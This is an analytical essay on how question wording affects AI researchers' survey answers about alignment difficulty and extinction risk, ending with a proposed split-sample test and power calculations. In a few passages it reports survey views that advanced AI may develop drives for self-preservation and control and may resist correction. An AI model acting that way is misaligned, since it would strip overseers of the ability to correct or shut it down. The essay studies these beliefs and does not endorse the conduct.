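In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and another 16% or so knew a little about it. The abstract incorrectly states that only 21% had "heard of" it.

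Respondents who were less familiar with safety concepts tended to be less concerned about catastrophe. Field calls this correlation strong, but the published correlations are weak. A correlation of 0 means that two things have no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means that one perfectly predicts the other. The correlation with believing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23 for knowing about instrumental convergence and −0.10 for knowing about the alignment problem. Someone one standard deviation more familiar than average with the alignment problem would score only about 0.12 points lower on the five-point scale for believing that these risks are overstated.

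Differences are larger on narrower questions. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The survey can't show whether learning about scalable oversight changed people's minds or whether people who were already worried chose to learn about it.

In Gates's interviews, people who had heard of AI alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the argument for it, but 30 of the 55 who accepted the argument had not heard of alignment before.

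If familiarity has so little to do with opinion, surveying a better-informed sample instead of AI researchers in general might not give very different answers on average. People can also have a view about an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of the sample barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". Russell's passage also gives newcomers enough information to understand the worry.

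Judging how hard alignment is requires knowing which solutions people have tried, why they failed and what remains to be done. Researchers new to the problem don't know this, so their answers probably reflect how daunting it sounds. Neither Field nor Gates tested whether specialists and newcomers understand "hard" differently.

Field found that respondents imagine future AI differently. Some tended to see it as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people could always turn off. Others expected something more like an agent with its own drives. This difference could easily affect how they read Russell's passage. A respondent who imagines a tool might take "this problem" to mean careless instructions, which engineers can correct after a bad result, while one who imagines an agent might think of a system that resists correction.

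Field also gave each participant one of four short texts at random, including an excerpt from the 2014 essay by Russell that AI Impacts quotes. Participants rated the excerpt the most convincing of the four, but none of the texts had a clear effect on their beliefs. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The result is still consistent with the idea that people's answers to the Russell question mostly reflect views they already held.

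### What happens when an interviewer explains a word

Survey researchers have studied unclear words in much simpler questions. In 1992 Floyd Fowler reported an experiment in which he rewrote several health survey questions that people had trouble understanding, then compared answers to the old and new versions. One question asked how many days a week people ate butter. When the new wording told them not to count margarine, the share who answered "none" rose from 33% to 55%. Many people had evidently been counting margarine, which couldn't be seen from the original answers alone.

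In a more elaborate experiment, published by Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad in 1997, professional interviewers telephoned 43 people and asked them questions from US government surveys about housing, work and purchases. The respondents answered on behalf of people the researchers had invented, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Some interviewers had to read the questions exactly as written and leave the interpretation to the respondent, while others could explain what the words meant.

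When a fictional case clearly fitted the question, nearly all answers were correct, whether interviewers stuck to the script or could explain the question. Other cases were less clear, such as whether somebody who had bought a floor lamp had bought furniture. (Under the official definition, they had not.) In these cases, 28% of answers were correct when interviewers stuck to the script and 87% when they could explain. The interviews with explanations took more than three times as long.

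These figures don't carry over to alignment, because the researchers had definitions of "butter" and "furniture" that they could use to mark an answer right or wrong, whereas "How hard is alignment?" may have no single correct answer. An interviewer who told Tomas that "hard" means "needing a lot of work" would be asking him a new question, and his original answer would not have been a mistake. The experiments do show that people will readily answer a question while giving an ordinary word a meaning the researchers didn't intend, and this can surely happen with "hard" too.

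Conrad and Schober (2000) measured the effect of explanations without needing to know the correct answers. They interviewed a national sample twice, using the same questions, and gave no explanations in the first interview. In the second, 11% of answers changed among the half of respondents who again got no explanations, and 22% changed among the half who could get them. The difference of 11 percentage points is a rough measure of how many answers depended on how respondents had understood the words.

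AI Impacts could do the same with the Russell question. It could ask a few hundred researchers how hard the problem is, then ask them again a month later, this time telling half of them that "hard" means the amount of work needed. If both groups changed their answers equally often, most respondents were probably already thinking about effort, or about something that led them to the same answer.

### Asking people what they had in mind

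Cognitive interviews, in which people think aloud as they answer, are a more direct method. AI Impacts already uses them to test its questions before a survey. To measure how common each interpretation of a question is, researchers would have to interview a random sample of the people they want to survey and publish the results.

Each respondent would read Russell's passage and tick an answer while thinking aloud. The interviewer would then ask neutral questions, such as "What did 'hard' mean to you?", "Which other problems were you comparing it with?" and "What would count as solving it?" Ines would talk about researcher-years, and Tomas about getting it right the first time. The interviewer shouldn't mention the six senses beforehand, because they could suggest meanings the respondent hadn't considered. Two people would classify each transcript separately and compare their results, a check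 Gates's interviews lacked.

A small study could be informative. By the earlier bounds calculation, the 57% guarantees a majority among the people who used a particular sense only if they make up more than 86% of respondents. If exactly 86% of respondents were thinking about effort, the chance that 20 randomly chosen respondents all were would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, and a smaller share would make it even less likely. So if all 20 interviewees turned out to be thinking about effort, researchers could be fairly confident that more than 86% of respondents were too.

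A mixed result would require more interviews, but the estimate could be less precise. If 25 of 50 people were thinking about effort, the true share would probably lie between 36% and 64%. That range is wide but entirely far below 86%, so nobody could present the 57% as a majority view on how much effort alignment needs.

People don't always know why they gave an answer, and some will invent a reason when an interviewer asks for one. Asking them to think aloud before any follow-up questions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Some respondents may also have ticked "harder" because the passage sounded serious, without any particular sense of "hard" in mind. Researchers should record these respondents separately instead of pressing them to choose a sense, since their answers don't measure any of the six.

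Researchers could begin with the existing conversations. Gates has made many of the transcripts public and welcomes more systematic labelling. The transcripts contain many hours of AI researchers explaining, in their own words, what they find worrying or unconvincing about the problem, but can't show how anyone would have answered the Russell question.

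## How far wording changes the answers in surveys about AI

Ines and Tomas read "hard" differently, but this need not distort a survey's total. If most AI researchers think alignment needs both more work and more reliability than other problems, about the same share will tick "harder" whichever sense they have in mind. A split-sample test, which gives random groups different wordings, would show whether this is true, but nobody seems to have run one on the hardness question. Researchers have compared wordings for other questions about AI, and the effects range from nothing measurable to a factor of several hundred thousand.

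### Every task and every occupation

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another 774 when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

In all three rounds, respondents gave much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

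| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI has since moved much faster in areas such as mathematics than these respondents expected, so the dates are outdated. The gap between them is still informative, because it doesn't depend on either date being right.

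The gap also appears in the plain medians for 2016, which AI Impacts published separately, where it was 50 years. Respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 50% answered 40 years for tasks and 90 years for occupations. Those who were asked for the chance within 20 years answered 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations, a thousandfold difference. The people asked about occupations had also named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Their median answer was 100 years for that job and 90 years for all jobs, although machines can't take over all jobs before they can do that one.

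Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. The occupation question also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have led respondents to give later dates. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have estimated when companies will actually replace people, even though both questions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption".

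The last possibility is the most relevant to alignment, because the hardness question neither mentions adoption nor excludes it. If some researchers think about adoption even when instructed not to, others may well do so without such an instruction. AI Impacts could test each explanation by changing one feature at a time, for example by asking about all occupations without first asking about the four jobs.

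### Giving a date or giving a probability

AI Impacts also splits its respondents in half for every question about timing. One half gets a probability, such as 50%, and says how many years it will take for the event to become that likely. The other half gets a number of years and says how likely the event is by then. Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same beliefs either way.

In 2023, half the sample was given probabilities and asked for years, and the other half was given years and asked for probabilities. The date by which AI had a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. Neither group's answers alone would have given the resulting forecast of 2047.

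The 2016 medians suggest that the format matters more for some events than for others.

| Event | Years until a 50% chance | Chance by that year, according to the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace truck drivers | 10 | 50% |
| Machines can do every task | 40 | 30% |
| Machines can replace AI researchers | 50 | 10% |

The two halves gave similar answers about truck drivers but very different ones about AI researchers. Three rows are too few to establish a rule, but people probably have firmer views about driverless trucks, which they can already picture, than about machines doing AI research. Questions about aligning a highly advanced AI seem closer to the one about AI researchers.

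By contrast, a later survey with the same two formats found no significant difference between them. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when an AI system will have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the formats, which gave a p-value of 0.882. This means that if the format had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 88% of the time.

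The unprocessed answers differed more for distant dates. Researchers who were given dates and asked for probabilities gave a median of 70% for 2100, while those who were given probabilities and asked for dates reached 90% by the same year. The second group could not answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues think may have made their dates earlier.

The same change of format doubled the predicted wait in one survey of AI researchers and had no clear effect in another. Nobody can therefore estimate the effect of rewording the question about how hard alignment is from the effect of rewording another question.

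### A narrower risk with a higher probability

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent got one of three wordings at random. The first was about future AI advances causing this outcome, and the second was about human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it. The third, added in 2023, limited the first wording to the next 100 years.

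| Cause of the outcome | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

If people lose control of an advanced AI and it wipes them out, then AI advances have caused their extinction. But AI advances could also cause it in other ways, such as by helping somebody to design a weapon. With E for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances, and C for the cases that come from inability to control AI,

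P(E) = P(C) + P(E without C)

A single person who answered 5% for E and 10% for C would therefore give a probability of −5% to all the other ways AI could cause the outcome.

No respondent did this, because nobody was asked both questions. Everyone in both groups may have had consistent beliefs, and the groups could differ by chance. Medians also exaggerate small differences when people favour round numbers. If 51% of a group answer 5% and the rest answer 10%, the median is 5%. If two people in every hundred switched from 5% to 10%, the median would be 10%. In 2023, 51.4% of the people asked about inability to control AI answered 10% or more, so their median was only just 10%. Across the three wordings, the lowest share answering 10% or more was 41.2%.

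The means don't jump in this way, so they provide a check. In 2023 they differed by 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 difference was 4.8 points, or about 1.8 standard errors. Chance could explain that year on its own, but the difference is in the same direction, so chance is a poor explanation of the two years together.

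Vividness is a better explanation. "Future AI advances" gives a respondent little to imagine, whereas people losing control of their machines is a familiar story. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a similar result with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance of a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another estimated the chance of both such a break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave higher probabilities, although the combination can't be more likely than the break alone.

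Respondents may also have read the two questions differently. Being unable to control advanced AI is itself a kind of disempowerment, so some people may have estimated the chance of losing control and paid little attention to the rest of the question.

In the October 2025 FAQ from AI Impacts, Grace reasons that a broader risk must be at least as likely as a narrower risk it includes. She argues that if one random group gives at least 5% to extinction within 100 years, another gives at least 5% to a more specific cause, and a third gives at least 5% to AI causing extinction at any time, then the whole population puts the broadest risk at 5% or more. That conclusion is sound, but the same reasoning applied to the control question would put the broadest risk at 10% or more, and the people who were asked about that risk directly gave a median of 5%.

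In a fourth question about a similar outcome, AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to do every task, then to divide 100% among five kinds of result, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. This category is at least as broad as extinction and disempowerment, and respondents could take very capable AI for granted, so if anything the mean should have been higher than 16.2%. Having to divide 100% among five results probably led people to give the worst one a lower probability.

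Nearly everyone answered both this question and one of the three about extinction, so the anonymised answers could show how many individuals contradicted themselves. A comparison between random groups can't show that.

### Percentages and odds

Ezra Karger and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among members of the public. In 2022 the institute asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of various disasters by 2100 as a percentage. The median was 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples of other probabilities: 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for a person dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming a US president.

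The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

The examples and the format changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Readers argued about this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One thought the very rare examples had pulled the estimates down. Another pointed out that people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections, so "1 in X" might suggest a tiny number even without examples. They agreed that a good test would show some people the rare examples as percentages and others common examples as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

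An employee of the institute expected the new format to sway AI experts and superforecasters less than the graduates, because they have firmer opinions or more practice with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If the format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of ten thousand, it would influence them less than it did the graduates but would still completely change how their views sounded.

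Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that her respondents' 5% probably does mean something like 5%. A person whose real estimate was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave much higher numbers, and she finds it hard to believe that people who wrote 10% or 50% were also trying to express a minuscule chance. She knew of only one observation of the effect. She adds that even if it turned out to be common, the lower answers might be no more reliable than the higher ones.

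The argument about whole numbers is less convincing than it looks, because the graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million when the format changed. They may have had only a vague feeling that extinction was unlikely, rather than a settled estimate that they rounded badly, and taken from each format a different idea of how small a number to give.

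Her best evidence is that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other AI researchers. The ones who have thought about it a lot have probably come across other rare events for comparison, so if examples reliably reduced estimates, theirs should be lower. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because worry may have led them to think about the subject. AI Impacts could settle it by giving a few hundred of its respondents the "1 in X" version.

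Comparisons between question formats can also mislead when the questions cover different periods. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reports in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* that an estimated 66% of US adults had earlier called extinction from AI in the next ten years "not at all likely", and 46% had said the same about the next 50 years. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety.) When it later asked for a percentage chance by 2100, the median was 15% and the mean 26%. The longer period, rather than the switch from words to numbers, probably explains much of the difference between the ten-year result and the later answers.

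### One change that made no difference

In 2023 AI Impacts also tested a change to its question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. The old version listed four examples of such research, including work on making AI systems easier to interpret and on long-term existential risks. The new version added research on finding and reducing biases in AI models. Each version went to a random group of respondents.

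Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers of people whose question included bias in safety research and those whose question did not (p = 0.564, 1,329 respondents). The average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, and the sample was large enough to make a difference of more than about 0.15 standard deviations unlikely. Some people might have expected a large effect, because bias is a much less speculative concern than extinction and including it could have made researchers who dismiss existential risk keener on safety research.

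This is good evidence that AI researchers don't respond to every change in wording, but weaker evidence that clarifying the word "hard" wouldn't affect their answers. Adding a fifth example to a list of four didn't change the main question, and respondents could see that "safety research" already covered a wide range of work. Specifying one sense of "hard", however, would change what respondents are rating.

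### What a single wording leaves unknown

In the FAQ, Grace lists using several wordings as one of the survey's strengths. AI Impacts found early on that answers were sensitive to apparently unimportant choices, and has kept the different versions ever since. She can therefore say that the median for extinction or something similarly bad was at least 5% across four questions. There is no comparable check on the finding that 57% of respondents called Russell's problem harder or much harder than others, because everyone who rated its hardness got the same wording.

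The very large effect in the Karger experiment probably doesn't apply to the question about hardness, because respondents choose from five labelled options and don't have to state a tiny probability. The smaller effects are more relevant. Naming a cause of extinction moved the share of people whose answers were above a fixed threshold by several percentage points, and a ten-point shift in the hardness answers would be enough to reduce a 57% majority to 47%.

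Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, argues that researchers have to ask at least two versions of a question and compare the results to learn how much the wording influenced them. Bouchard suspected that the panel's scenarios of AI progress, the slowest of which was already ambitious, had raised forecasters' expectations. Somebody defended the question, arguing that its results showed no sign of such an effect, and Bouchard answered that results from one version can't reveal how large the effect was.

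Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, agreed that wording matters and wrote that the panel includes tests of it, with results to follow. Murphy also distinguished a question's wording from the method people use to enter very low probabilities, and said the Karger result concerned the method.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested different senses of "hard". Dreksler and colleagues come closest in method, since they assigned formats at random to a similar population, but both formats were about the same event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at a Harvard event, using the AI Impacts extinction question with two changes. It told people to assume that AI development would continue largely unimpeded, and it offered ranges instead of an empty box. Everyone got the new version, so the study can't show what either change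 did.

### A test with one version for each sense

AI Impacts could run the missing test in its next survey. Every respondent would read Russell's passage as before, then answer one of these questions, chosen at random.

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Original | How hard do you think this problem is, compared to other problems in AI? |
| Failure by default | If developers did no special work on this problem, how likely would it be to cause serious failures, compared to other problems in AI? |
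| Effort needed | How much work will it take to solve this problem, compared to other problems in AI? |
| Reliability needed | How reliable would a solution have to be, compared to solutions to other problems in AI? |
| Chance of solving it in time | How likely is it that researchers will still not have solved this problem when people first need a solution, compared to other problems in AI? |
| Difficulty relative to other AI problems | How hard is this problem overall, compared to getting AI to plan reliably over many months? |
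| Difficulty of getting solutions adopted | Once a solution exists, how hard will it be to get companies and governments to use it, compared to solutions to other problems in AI? |

All seven would have five options, with higher options meaning greater difficulty. The version about relative difficulty names a particular problem because the original already mentions "other problems in AI" and leaves respondents to choose which. Keeping a group with the original wording would also preserve the comparison with 2016, as AI Impacts did when it kept the old question on safety research alongside the new one.

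The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true shares who would choose one of the top two options in two versions, with n people in each group. Chance makes the observed difference vary, with a standard error of

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

By the usual 5% standard, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all surveys would find a smaller one and miss it. To detect it 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

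n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If one version gets 57% and another gets 47%, then

n = 7.84 × (0.2451 + 0.2491) / 0.01 ≈ 390

Each group therefore needs about 390 people. The number changes quickly with the size of the difference.

| True difference, starting from 57% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,550 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 15 points | 170 |
| 20 points | 95 |

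Seven groups of 390 would total 2,730 people, nearly as many as took the whole 2023 survey. Seven versions also give 21 possible pairs, and about one of them would look significant by chance even if wording made no difference. The researchers should say in advance which pairs they will compare. If they compared each of the six new versions with the original and tightened the significance threshold to allow for six tests, they would need about 600 people in each group.

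A smaller test would be more practical. The most useful comparison is between effort and reliability, the senses that divide Ines and Tomas. Two groups would each get one of these wordings, and a third would get the original question. Three groups of 390 would require 1,170 people. About 1,320 answered the hardness question in 2023, so AI Impacts could have run this test that year without recruiting anyone else. The 270 or so respondents in 2022 would have been too few, since a survey with groups of 90 can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

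If 40% of the effort group and 75% of the reliability group chose one of the top two options, anyone quoting the 57% would have to say which kind of difficulty it measures. If both new versions instead gave results close to the original, the ambiguity would matter much less for the total, and the 57% would deserve more trust than it does now. Close results could still hide a small difference, because with groups of 390, a true difference of five points would go undetected about seven times in ten.

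The test still couldn't show what people had in mind when they answered the original question. AI Impacts could learn more by asking the original group, after they answered, what they took "hard" to mean.
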